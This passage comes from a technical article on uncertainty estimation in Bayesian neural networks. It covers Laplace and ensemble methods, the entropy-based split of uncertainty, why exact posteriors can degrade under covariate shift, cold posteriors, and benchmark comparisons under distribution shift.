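2. Compute the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(w|D) at ŵ. It measures how sharply the posterior density falls in each direction.
3. Approximate the posterior by a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹, which is wide where the density falls slowly.
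4. For a new input, treat the network's output f as a linear function of the weights near ŵ. If J is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, the output has variance s² = J H⁻¹ Jᵀ.

With two classes, the predicted probability is then approximately

sigmoid( f / √(1 + πs²/8) )

where the sigmoid function turns a score into a probability. A score of 3 gives 95% if s² is zero, 93% if s² is 1 and 71% if s² is 25. The sign of the score never changes, so this version of the method can lower the network's confidence but cannot correct a wrong answer. It needs one pass through the network, the gradient J and no sampling.

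The normal approximation describes the posterior only near one solution. Its covariance matrix is also hard to store, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. For a network with 25 million weights, the matrix would take about 2,500 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Many implementations keep only the diagonal or small blocks of the matrix, which discards most of the correlations. Daxberger and colleagues instead keep all the correlations among a small subset of the weights and fix the rest at their MAP values. With a subset of 25,000 weights, the matrix takes 2.5 gigabytes.

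They choose the subset of weights that keeps the new posterior as close as possible to the full one in Wasserstein distance. If one ignores correlations, fixing a weight at its mean adds its variance to the squared distance, so the best weights to keep in the subset are those with the highest variance. In their tests, ignoring correlations when choosing the subset did much less harm than ignoring them in the posterior itself.

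SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a normal distribution to the weights visited in the last phase of ordinary training, when they keep moving around a good solution. The developer records the mean of these weights and a compressed covariance, then draws weights from the distribution and averages their predictions. The distribution again covers one region of weight space, and its width depends on the learning rate as well as the data.

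Last-layer methods treat only the output layer as uncertain. If the layer before it has 2,048 units and there are two classes, a Laplace covariance has about 4.2 million entries, which is easy to store. Each prediction needs one pass through the earlier layers and a small extra calculation for the output layer. However, the method ignores uncertainty about what the earlier layers compute. If those layers give a fox the same features as a typical dog, the model makes the same prediction for both, with the same confidence. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) addresses this by constraining the earlier layers so that inputs far from the training data also have distant features. It then replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

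### Deep ensembles, and whether they are Bayesian

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained independently from different random starting weights. Ensembles commonly have five members, which requires storing five networks and running each input through all of them. Unlike methods that fit a distribution around one solution, an ensemble covers several distant solutions, but it represents each by a single network and weights them all equally, regardless of their posterior probability.

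Some ensemble variants reduce training or storage by making the members less independent. A snapshot ensemble consists of copies of one network saved at different points in its training. BatchEnsemble members share one set of weights, which each member rescales differently. Gillis and Trappenberg report that BatchEnsemble members make nearly identical predictions, so averaging them adds little.

Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian model average. They reasoned that this average is an integral over all the solutions, so a few networks from different regions of parameter space may represent it better than many from the same region.

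Izmailov and colleagues, including both men, later tested this by comparing several methods with their HMC samples on CIFAR-10. In the table, agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC have the same top answer. The probability gap is the total variation distance between their predictions, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Probability gap |
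|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 |

The ensemble came about as close to HMC as SGLD did and closer than mean-field variational inference, even though SGLD and variational inference are Bayesian by design. But the ensemble had 50 members, so the result may not hold for ensembles with the usual five. None of the methods that use less compute than HMC matched it as closely as HMC's own chains matched each other.

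There is also a case against interpreting ensembles as Bayesian. Training ensemble members does not involve sampling from a posterior, and adding members only gives a better estimate of which solutions training tends to reach. For example, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has one best solution, which training reaches from any starting point. All ensemble members are then identical and their disagreement is zero, even with only ten training examples, for which the Bayesian posterior would be wide.

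A small linear example supports both sides. Each member of the ensemble predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 2. Gradient training on the squared error moves w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at its random starting value. The members therefore agree on the input (5, 0) but disagree on (0, 1), where their predictions have the same standard deviation α as the starting weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that, for models of this kind, the variance of the predictions is α² times the squared length of the part of the input that is not a combination of training inputs. This is also the exact posterior variance if the labels have no noise and the prior has standard deviation α, so the ensemble samples from a posterior in this case. But developers choose α to make training run well, not to express a belief about the weights,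 and halving it would halve the disagreement on (0, 1) without any change in the data.

Whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian thus depends on whether its random starts act as draws from a sensible prior. Anchored ensembles make this explicit by giving each member its own random draw from the prior and penalising it during training for moving away from that draw. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this method approximates the posterior but recovers it exactly only under restrictive conditions.

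### Newer posteriors for large networks

In the linear example, the training data leave w₂ free, and large networks have many such free directions. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, a network produces 500,000 outputs, so a network with 25 million weights has at least 24.5 million directions in which a small change leaves every training prediction the same.

One recent posterior varies the weights only in the free directions, where a small change leaves the training predictions unchanged. It is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a variance of one in every free direction and zero in all others. The free directions form the null space of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the training predictions respond to changes in the weights. To draw a sample, an algorithm starts with a random change to the weights and removes the part that would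 alter the predictions on one batch of training data. It cycles through the batches in this way until there is almost nothing left to remove. The algorithm never has to store the matrix, which is enormous. A second algorithm estimates the variance of a prediction without sampling, using a compressed description of the directions that do affect the training predictions.

Samples from this posterior preserve the network's fit to the training data as long as they change the weights only slightly, whereas samples from an ordinary Laplace approximation often worsen it. However, the method treats the training data as exact, so it assigns no uncertainty to a direction in weight space that the data constrain only weakly, for example through a few noisy labels.

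*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) reduces the number of parameters needed for variational inference by writing each m × n weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A is m × r and B is n × r. The entries of A and B have independent normal distributions, which take 2r(m + n) parameters to describe instead of 2mn. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with r = 16, that is 64,000 instead of two million. The weights in W can still be correlated, because changing one entry of A affects a whole row of W. This method restricts W to rank at most r, and Toure and Stephens bound the resulting increase in loss by the distance between the best full matrix and the nearest matrix of that rank. In their experiments, the method used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks and its predictions were competitive, although the ensembles sometimes gave higher probability to the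 correct labels on data similar to the training data.

Kim instead measures closeness by comparing gradients of log densities. The method draws weights from the current q, uses a small batch to compute the gradient of the log posterior at those weights, and adjusts q so that the gradient of its log density matches. A penalty keeps each new q near the previous one. With this objective, q may be less likely to cover only one peak of the posterior than with the ELBO. Kim applied the method to Vision Transformers, a widely used kind of large image network. His proof that q converges to the posterior assumes that the chosen family of distributions can represent the posterior, and he acknowledges that the usual families may not be flexible enough.

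### Turning disagreement into a number

All the methods that produce several predictions let the developer measure disagreement in the same way. The usual measure uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), which is zero for a certain prediction and log 2, or 0.693 nats, for a 50/50 prediction between two classes. If p₁, …, p_M are the members' predictions and p̄ is their average, the split is

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + disagreement

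The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members' predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty, because it measures the doubt that would remain if we knew which member was right. The difference between the two represents epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from p̄, so it is zero only if all members agree.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
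|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 70/30 | 30/70 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in all three cases, which differ only in the members' individual predictions. When the members give 99/1 and 1/99, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the user has reason to ask for more data or a second opinion.

The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much learning the true weights would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls this a fundamentally Bayesian object because it requires the weights to be random. Computing it for an ensemble means treating the members as posterior samples, so the dispute over whether ensembles are Bayesian also affects how to interpret the result.

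For numerical predictions, developers usually split the variance into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. If one member predicts 10 and another 14, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is the variance of the two means, which is 4, and the total is 5. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that this method can miss disagreement that mutual information detects. Suppose one member predicts a value very close to 0 and the other predicts either −2 or 2 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so the epistemic variance is zero even though the members predict very different values.

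### Objections to the entropy split

*probly* (2026) describes the entropy split as standard practice but also reports criticism of it. Two members that give 70/30 and 30/70 favour different answers, as do two that give 99/1 and 1/99, but the first pair's epistemic score is only about an eighth of the second's. Lisa Wimmer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the measure lacks several expected properties, three of which are listed in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026).

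The epistemic uncertainty score should be the same for any two members whose predictions differ by the same amount, but it is not. If two members give a class probabilities of 40% and 60%, the score is 0.020 nats. If they give 79% and 99%, also a gap of 20 points, it is 0.062 nats, about three times as high.

The score should also be highest under complete ignorance, but mutual information does not meet this requirement. It is 0.193 nats when every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. It rises to 0.693 nats when the probability must be either 0 or 1, with both equally plausible, even though this rules out every value in between.

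*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) replies that such requirements are requirements on the loss function. Mutual information follows from the logarithmic loss, under which a change from 98% to 99% has a very different effect from a change from 50% to 51%. The squared error in the Brier score gives a different split, whose epistemic part is the variance of the members' probabilities. That variance is 0.01 for both pairs with a 20-point gap. On this view, no single measure is right for every application, and a developer should choose the one that reflects how serious different errors are in hers.

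*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the epistemic part also cannot exceed log N when there are N members. With five members the limit is 1.61 nats, even if there are a thousand classes. When the members are very confident, the split can also attribute most of the uncertainty to randomness in the outcome even though most members' predictions contain no randomness. For example, if four members give a class 100% and the fifth gives it 99%, the aleatoric part is 0.011 nats and the epistemic part is 0.003.

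Christensen and colleagues find that this is unavoidable for highly confident predictions. N members cannot produce some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, all of which have an aleatoric part of at most log(2)/N. They prove the exact boundary for two classes and conjecture it for more. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this range. In tests with image networks of 4 to 41 million weights, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest. Adding members raised the share, but Christensen and colleagues do not claim that the limit explains the whole decline. Another proposed cause is that a large network already averages over many smaller ones internally, so its copies' predictions differ less.

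Young objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would reduce. Suppose every training slide comes from hospital A, and hospital B uses one of two opposite labelling conventions, each equally likely, with nothing in A's slides to show which. The mutual information for a slide from B is 0.693 nats, so all the uncertainty is epistemic under the split, but a million more slides from A would not reduce it. One labelled slide from B would remove it. If one training slide in 10,000 came from B, more data would eventually help, but a collection of 1,000 slides would still have a 90% chance of containing none from B.

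An ensemble may not detect this uncertainty. Young proves that if training leads every network to the same best predictor, their disagreement shrinks to zero while the mutual information doesn't change. All the members would then give a slide from B the same 50/50 prediction, and the split would attribute all the uncertainty to randomness in the label.

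## Why an accurate posterior can do worse under shift

The usual argument for BNNs under distribution shift is that the many weight settings that fit the training data make similar predictions near the training inputs and different ones further away, so their averaged prediction should be confident on familiar inputs and uncertain on unfamiliar ones.

Izmailov and colleagues' HMC study includes a small example in which this works. They placed 120 training points in three separate intervals and generated the labels using a small network with random weights, plus a little noise. The HMC samples made similar predictions near the training points and widely varying ones away from them, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations of the average prediction. But the model had the same architecture as the network that generated the labels, its prior was the distribution used to draw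 that network's weights, and its noise level was correct, which nobody could ensure for a real problem.

### What the argument assumes

The argument has three premises:

- some weight setting gives the right label probabilities, on the shifted inputs as well as the training inputs;
- the prior gives each possible function a sensible probability;
- the sampled weights represent the posterior accurately.

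Suppose that nature draws the weights from the prior and the network with those weights generates the labels. Bayes' rule then guarantees that, over many repetitions of this process, events to which the model average gives a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. This is true at any input, as long as whoever picks the input knows no more about the weights than the training data reveal. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) state in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* that the posterior is optimal if the prior is a correct model of how the data arise.

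However, a developer works in only one world. Suppose two label rules agree on every training input, but on a new kind of input one always gives "dog" and the other always gives "fox". If both rules are equally probable under the prior, the model average gives each answer 50%. That is right on average over the two worlds but miscalibrated in each, because the answer is always "dog" in one and always "fox" in the other. No method can be calibrated in both, and Adlam and colleagues note that perfect calibration under arbitrary shift is impossible.

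Bayes' rule gives no guarantees when the true label rule is outside the model, or when the prior gives that rule far too little probability. A 95% interval may then still contain the truth 95% of the time, or it may never contain it.

### The most accurate posterior so far meets corrupted images

Most tests of BNNs leave the third premise in doubt because they use approximations that need little compute, and a bad result may come from the approximation. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to remove that doubt as far as possible, running it on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Their three CIFAR-10 chains took about 61 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for one ordinary network and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 networks.

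They then tested the models on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, at five intensities. The table gives accuracy in percent, with results for the corrupted images averaged over all kinds and intensities.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 18.7 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 10.5 |
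| Deep ensemble (50 networks) | 88.5 | 77.0 | 11.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 11.1 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 12.4 |

HMC had the highest accuracy on clean images and the lowest on corrupted ones. Its average on corrupted images was only 0.1 points below the single network's, which is effectively a tie because the single network's results varied by about 1.8 points between runs. At high corruption intensities, however, the single network was more accurate. A variant of SGLD matched HMC's clean predictions more closely than plain SGLD did, but was less accurate on corrupted images (76.4%). Izmailov and colleagues suggest that when other Bayesian methods do well on corrupted data, it may be a sign that they approximate the posterior poorly.

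The argument for BNNs is that they will be uncertain where they are likely to be wrong, so low accuracy alone would not refute it. But HMC's probabilities were not reliably better either. Its log-likelihood, which measures the probability a model gives to the correct labels, was poor on most corruptions, and its calibration error was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than that of the other methods.

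HMC did better at out-of-distribution detection. Izmailov and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from another dataset and treated low confidence as a sign that an image was foreign. The score is the probability that a random foreign image gets lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image, so guessing would score 0.5. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors.

| Foreign images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
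|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other objects) | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting house numbers and equally good at detecting CIFAR-100 images. The specialised detectors were far better than both on house numbers, which look nothing like the training images. The posterior average therefore gave some warning of unfamiliar objects, but it often failed to recognise familiar objects in corrupted images.

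### A weight that the data do not constrain

Two months later, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proposed an explanation. Its simplest case is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background. Some pixels near the border, which the paper calls dead pixels, are black in every training image.

A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network computes φ(Σ xᵢwᵢ + b), where φ is the activation function. If pixel k has intensity zero in every training image, the product x_k w_k is zero whatever the weight w_k is, so the likelihood does not depend on w_k. Suppose the prior also treats w_k as independent of the other weights, which I write as w_rest. Then

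p(w|D) ∝ [p(D|w_rest) p(w_rest)] · p(w_k)

The posterior of w_k is therefore the same as its prior, however many images the developer collects. Each sampled network has a random value for this weight, while the MAP solution has the prior's mode, which is zero for the usual normal prior. If the border pixels light up in use, they have no effect on the MAP network, but each sampled network multiplies them by random weights.

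Suppose there are 100 dead pixels, noise gives each an intensity of 0.5, and the prior variance is 0.2, the value in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The noise then adds a random amount to the unit's input, with a variance over the sampled networks of

100 × 0.5² × 0.2 = 5

That is a standard deviation of 2.2. The follow-up study used a prior variance of 0.01 for its digit experiments. With that prior, the added variance is only 0.25, but noise with a standard deviation of 3 would raise it to about 9.

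In a linear model, these random contributions cancel when the developer averages over models, since they are as often positive as negative. The average prediction in Bayesian linear regression therefore equals the MAP prediction, and moving an input away from the training data only increases the variance, as the argument for BNNs predicts. In a neural network, the activation function prevents the contributions from cancelling. For example, a ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z), gives 1 when its input z is 1. If noise adds a variance of 5 to z, the average output rises to 1.48, because the unit sets negative values to zero and they no longer offset the positive ones. Izmailov and colleagues also prove, for bounded weights, that once a dead pixel is bright enough, a sampled network's answer typically depends only on its random weights, not on the rest of the image.

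The posterior is correct given the prior. Nothing in the training images shows that a bright border pixel is irrelevant to which digit someone wrote, so a person who shared the prior would also be unsure. But people know that a speck in the corner doesn't turn a 3 into an 8, whereas the prior gives corner pixels no less importance than central ones. The MAP network copes with the noise, which shows that the model contains a good solution, so the premise that fails is the one about the prior.

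### From dead pixels to whole images

The same problem arises with any linear relation that holds throughout the training data, so removing dead pixels, though easy, would not eliminate it. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal intensity. The data then constrain only the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior distribution. If the two pixels differ in a test image, the randomness in w₁ − w₂ affects the prediction.

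The follow-up study checked this on MNIST by finding the directions in which the training images vary most and least. Along directions with almost no variation, the sampled weights had nearly the same distribution as the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP solution. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

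A convolutional network slides a small filter of weights over the image, so no weight belongs to a particular pixel and dead pixels are not necessarily a problem. But the same result holds for patches. If all the patches that the filter covers satisfy a linear relation, the posterior for some combination of its weights is the same as the prior. Shifting a digit sideways changes the patches little, and the convolutional BNN handled shifted digits well. Random noise breaks every such relation, and it was among the corruptions that hurt the network most.

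The largest gap that Izmailov and colleagues highlight comes from the 20-layer convolutional network in the HMC study. On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest pixelation, which redraws a picture in coarse blocks, HMC was 44% accurate and the MAP solution 69%, although HMC was more than 5 points better on clean images. The result for patches could explain this gap, but the direct evidence that corruptions break linear relations comes from digits, so the cause is less certain here.

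The same mechanism should also hurt performance without any shift when data are scarce, because a small sample satisfies many linear relations by chance. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and the MAP solution 66.4%. With 1,000, HMC reached 90.3% and the MAP solution 90.2%.

Most approximations that need little compute avoid the problem because they stay close to a MAP solution, in which the penalty on large weights has pulled the unconstrained weights towards zero. Each member of a deep ensemble, for example, is approximately a MAP solution. Mean-field variational inference avoids much of the problem because it cannot represent an unconstrained direction that combines several weights. On digits with Gaussian noise, it scored 62.5%, against 43.2% for HMC and 70.6% for the MAP solution. This limitation does not help with dead pixels, where the unconstrained direction is a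 single weight.

An accurate posterior does not always do worse under shift. In a test where ten pixels revealed the label in training images but not in test images, the convolutional BNN scored 64.3% and the MAP solution 48.6%, though an ensemble reached 73.0%. Adlam and colleagues found another counterexample using infinitely wide networks, for which the prior over functions is a Gaussian process with a known formula. On CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, the Bayesian version of a convolutional network had almost the same accuracy as the ordinary network (28.9% against 28.7%) but a much lower ECE (0.134 against 0.420).

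They conclude that ordinary training is partly responsible for poor calibration, and that the prior implied by random starting weights is not the whole cause. The networks were weak for CIFAR-10, with about 60% accuracy on clean images, but the result shows that careful Bayesian inference can improve calibration under a shift that leaves both models equally inaccurate.

### Priors that match the data

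In the HMC study, the shape of the prior hardly mattered, but the test data there resembled the training data. The shape could matter more under shift, because the prior alone determines the weights in every free direction. The follow-up study replaced the normal prior with Laplace, Student-t and one other family of priors. None of them solved the problem with noise, brightness and fog on digits, because they all still gave the weights of dead pixels substantial random values.

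Izmailov and colleagues therefore designed a prior, EmpCov, around the training inputs. The first-layer weights get a normal prior with covariance

aΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, a sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. A weight has a wide prior if its input varied a lot in training and a narrow one if it did not. For a dead pixel the prior variance is ε. With ε = 0.0001, the added variance in the example above falls from 5 to 0.0025. The prior uses the inputs but not the labels, and for convolutional networks Σ is the covariance of the patches.

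For a convolutional network on digits, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It also made a BNN on CIFAR-10 perform about as well as a deep ensemble on most shifts. It helped little with brightness and fog on digits, which raise the average intensity of the whole image. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. To limit this effect, a second prior keeps the sum close to zero. This prior greatly reduced the damage from brightness and fog but did not help with Gaussian noise.

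Each prior thus corrects for the kind of corruption it was designed to handle. EmpCov can also reduce accuracy. In the test with pixels that revealed the label, those pixels varied widely in training, so EmpCov gave them wide priors, and the fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 87.0%. The follow-up study mentions digits on patterned wallpaper as another difficult case, because most of the variation would come from the wallpaper.

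*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead proposes VIDS, a method whose prior depends on the input the model has to label. An ordinary posterior is the same for every test input. If a feature hardly varied in training, the data cannot separate its effect from a constant and are consistent with both a small and a large coefficient. VIDS becomes more uncertain when the new input is far from the training data. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

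EmpCov and VIDS make nearly opposite assumptions about a feature that did not vary in training. EmpCov treats the feature as irrelevant, while VIDS treats a change in it as a reason to be less confident. The developer cannot determine from the training data which assumption is right. EmpCov's is right for the border of a digit image. But if every patient in a study was about 40 years old, a model that ignores age will be as confident about an 80-year-old as about the patients in the study, when it should be less confident.

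### The dispute over cold posteriors

The other reply is to make the posterior narrower. A cold posterior raises the whole density to a power above one:

p_T(w|D) ∝ (p(D|w) p(w))^(1/T), with T < 1

T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and as T approaches zero the distribution concentrates on the MAP solution. In a free direction, a normal prior with variance α² gives a normal distribution with variance Tα². At T = 0.01 the added variance in the dead-pixel example falls from 5 to 0.05.

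In the HMC study, cooling the posterior to T = 0.001 closed the gap to ordinary training on noisy digits. The follow-up found that low temperatures helped with noise but did little for most other corruptions, and worsened results on images with altered brightness or added stripes. They also clearly hurt performance on clean CIFAR-10 images. Cooling reduces disagreement between the sampled networks on all inputs, including those where disagreement was a useful warning that the prediction might be wrong.

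A dispute about cooling had begun before these results. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that BNNs at T = 1 did worse than a single ordinary network even without shift, and that cooling greatly improved them. Cooling overstates the evidence, which should not help if Bayes' rule works as expected. Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the usual normal priors were inadequate.

Izmailov and colleagues disagreed. Their HMC samples beat ordinary networks at T = 1, and on film reviews no other temperature they tried gave higher accuracy. They then reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation. The table gives accuracy in percent for two versions of the network that normalise the signals between layers differently.

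| Normalisation | Data augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Batch | No | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling helped only with data augmentation, probably because augmentation gives the network many altered versions of each image while the likelihood counts the image once. Counting ten versions as ten independent examples would roughly raise the likelihood to the tenth power, as T = 0.1 does. The versions are not independent, however, so their number doesn't determine the right temperature.

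This explains much of the effect on images without assuming a flaw in Bayes' rule. Cooling can still be useful, because the highest accuracy in the table comes from a cold posterior with augmentation, and developers of image models normally want augmentation.

*Priors Matter* (2025) also reports the effect in deep Q-learning, where an agent learns by trial which actions bring rewards. On MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, performance rose as the temperature fell, with 50 runs at each of five temperatures. Image augmentation does not obviously explain this result. The paper cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictive performance when several conditions hold, including a large sample, but an agent starts with very little data. The best temperature can also depend on the prior. In a test with a Bayesian model that generates data, *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) finds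 that a cold posterior works best with a narrow prior, while a warm posterior (T above 1) works best with a wide prior.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the approximation is also a cause. One of them, *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026), studies variational inference in linear networks, which have no activation functions. It proves that, under a condition on the inputs, the best variational fit to a sufficiently wide network makes the same predictions as the prior, whatever the data. Cooling gives the data more weight. However, the paper tempers only the likelihood, which would not help with dead pixels. The likelihood does not depend on the weights attached to those pixels, so these weights keep their full prior variance at any temperature.

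*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that a suitable cold temperature can make mean-field predictions match those of the exact posterior. Mean-field distributions over weights are usually too narrow, but they can still overestimate the variance of predictions. In the earlier example, two weights each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.99. For the input (1, 1) the model predicts w₁ + w₂, which has a variance of 0.02 under the exact posterior and 0.04 under the mean-field fit. Cooling to T = 0.5 halves the mean-field variance to 0.02, which matches the exact posterior.

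For the input (1, −1) the model predicts w₁ − w₂, which the training data barely constrain. The exact variance is 3.98, and the mean-field fit understates it by a factor of 100. Cooling to T = 0.5 doubles that factor to 200. A developer who chooses the temperature on data like the training data can therefore correct the uncertainty on such data but make the model even more overconfident after a shift.

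## How well cheaper Bayesian methods signal doubt

HMC takes far too much computation for most developers, who use ensembles, dropout, variational inference or a Laplace approximation instead. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of such methods under distribution shift. They also included temperature scaling, which is not Bayesian.

### Why temperature scaling fails as the shift grows

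Temperature scaling divides a classifier's scores z by a single number T before turning them into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(z_y/T) / Σ exp(z_k/T)

The developer picks the temperature T that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on held-out data. A T above one lowers the confidence of every prediction and a T below one raises it, without changing the top answer. This temperature is unrelated to the temperature of a cold posterior.

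Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a constant T fitted on held-out images. This corrects overconfidence on familiar data, but it can't account for the overconfidence that fog adds. Suppose a network with two classes is always 90% confident on held-out images but is right only 80% of the time. Setting T = log 9 / log 4 = 1.58 lowers its confidence to 80%. On foggy images, the same network is 85% confident and right half the time. The same T lowers that confidence to 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks only from 35 points to 25. An ensemble can do better because its members may agree on a clear photograph and disagree on a foggy one, which lowers the ensemble's confidence only on the foggy one.

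### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test images, made with the same corruptions as in the HMC study. They also trained networks on 37 million records of online advertisements to predict whether a user clicks, and simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones. The table gives the median Brier score over the shifted versions of each dataset, followed by the median ECE. Lower is better for both, and these Brier scores are summed over the classes, not averaged.

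| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 / 0.127 | 0.733 / 0.102 | 0.385 / 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 / 0.049 | 0.726 / 0.072 | 0.391 / 0.113 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 / 0.034 | 0.754 / 0.043 | 0.373 / 0.085 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.299 / 0.037 | 0.667 / 0.032 | 0.366 / 0.100 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.363 / 0.064 | – | 0.512 / 0.254 |
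| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.431 / 0.135 | 0.766 / 0.106 | 0.396 / 0.127 |

The ensemble had the best Brier score on all three datasets, and on the two image datasets it was also the most accurate method under shift. Its advantage over temperature scaling grew with the shift. On the mildest quarter of the CIFAR-10 distortions, ECE was at most 0.022 for temperature scaling and 0.031 for the ensemble. On the harshest quarter, it was at least 0.180 for temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. On the advertisements, temperature scaling was worse than leaving the network's probabilities unadjusted.

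An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, which might explain its advantage. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in single networks, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration at medium and high shift. They also tried ensembles of up to 50 members. Adding members kept helping, but five gave most of the gain.

Variational inference did best on MNIST, where it was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or shifted ones. It did worse on larger tasks. Ovadia and colleagues had to restrict it to one layer in each block of the network and remove the normalisation between layers to make it work on CIFAR-10, and it still did worse than dropout. They could not get it to work well on ImageNet or with the recurrent network they used for text. On the advertising data,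 where about a quarter of users click, its scores match those of a network that gives every click a probability of zero.

The other methods also did poorly on the advertisement data. Predicting the average click rate for every user would give a Brier score of about 0.38. At the median level of shift, the ordinary network was no better than this, and the ensemble was only slightly better.

Ovadia and colleagues trained a text classifier on ten newsgroup topics, then gave it posts on ten others, for which it had no correct answer. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the unfamiliar posts. The two methods that treated just the last layer as uncertain gave more confident wrong answers than the ordinary network.

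### Shifts from real applications

Artificial distortions are convenient but may not resemble the changes that a deployed model meets. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, therefore used six datasets from WILDS:

- satellite images for estimating wealth in African regions;
- satellite images of land use from later years;
- wildlife photographs from new camera locations, with 182 species;
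- microscope images of cells from new experimental batches, with 1,139 treatments;
- online comments that a model labels as toxic or not, scored on the worst demographic group;
- product reviews by new reviewers.

They fine-tuned pretrained networks on every task except the first, for which they trained from scratch. They reported both the usual ECE and a signed version, in which overconfidence and underconfidence give gaps of opposite sign.

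Seligmann and colleagues also built ensembles by training several posteriors with the same method (SWAG, dropout or variational inference) and averaging over all of them. On the image classification tasks, these ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated than any single posterior. Most of the gain came from having several members, and replacing each member of a deep ensemble with a small posterior improved the results only slightly.

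On the wealth task, the deep ensemble's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the true values in the harder of the urban and rural areas. The best method on the public WILDS leaderboard, which includes methods designed for distribution shift, had a correlation of 0.53. But the differences on this task are smaller than the noise.

The signed error also shows that ensembling lowers confidence whether or not it was too high. On the wildlife photographs, a single last-layer Laplace approximation was well calibrated, and an ensemble of them was underconfident.

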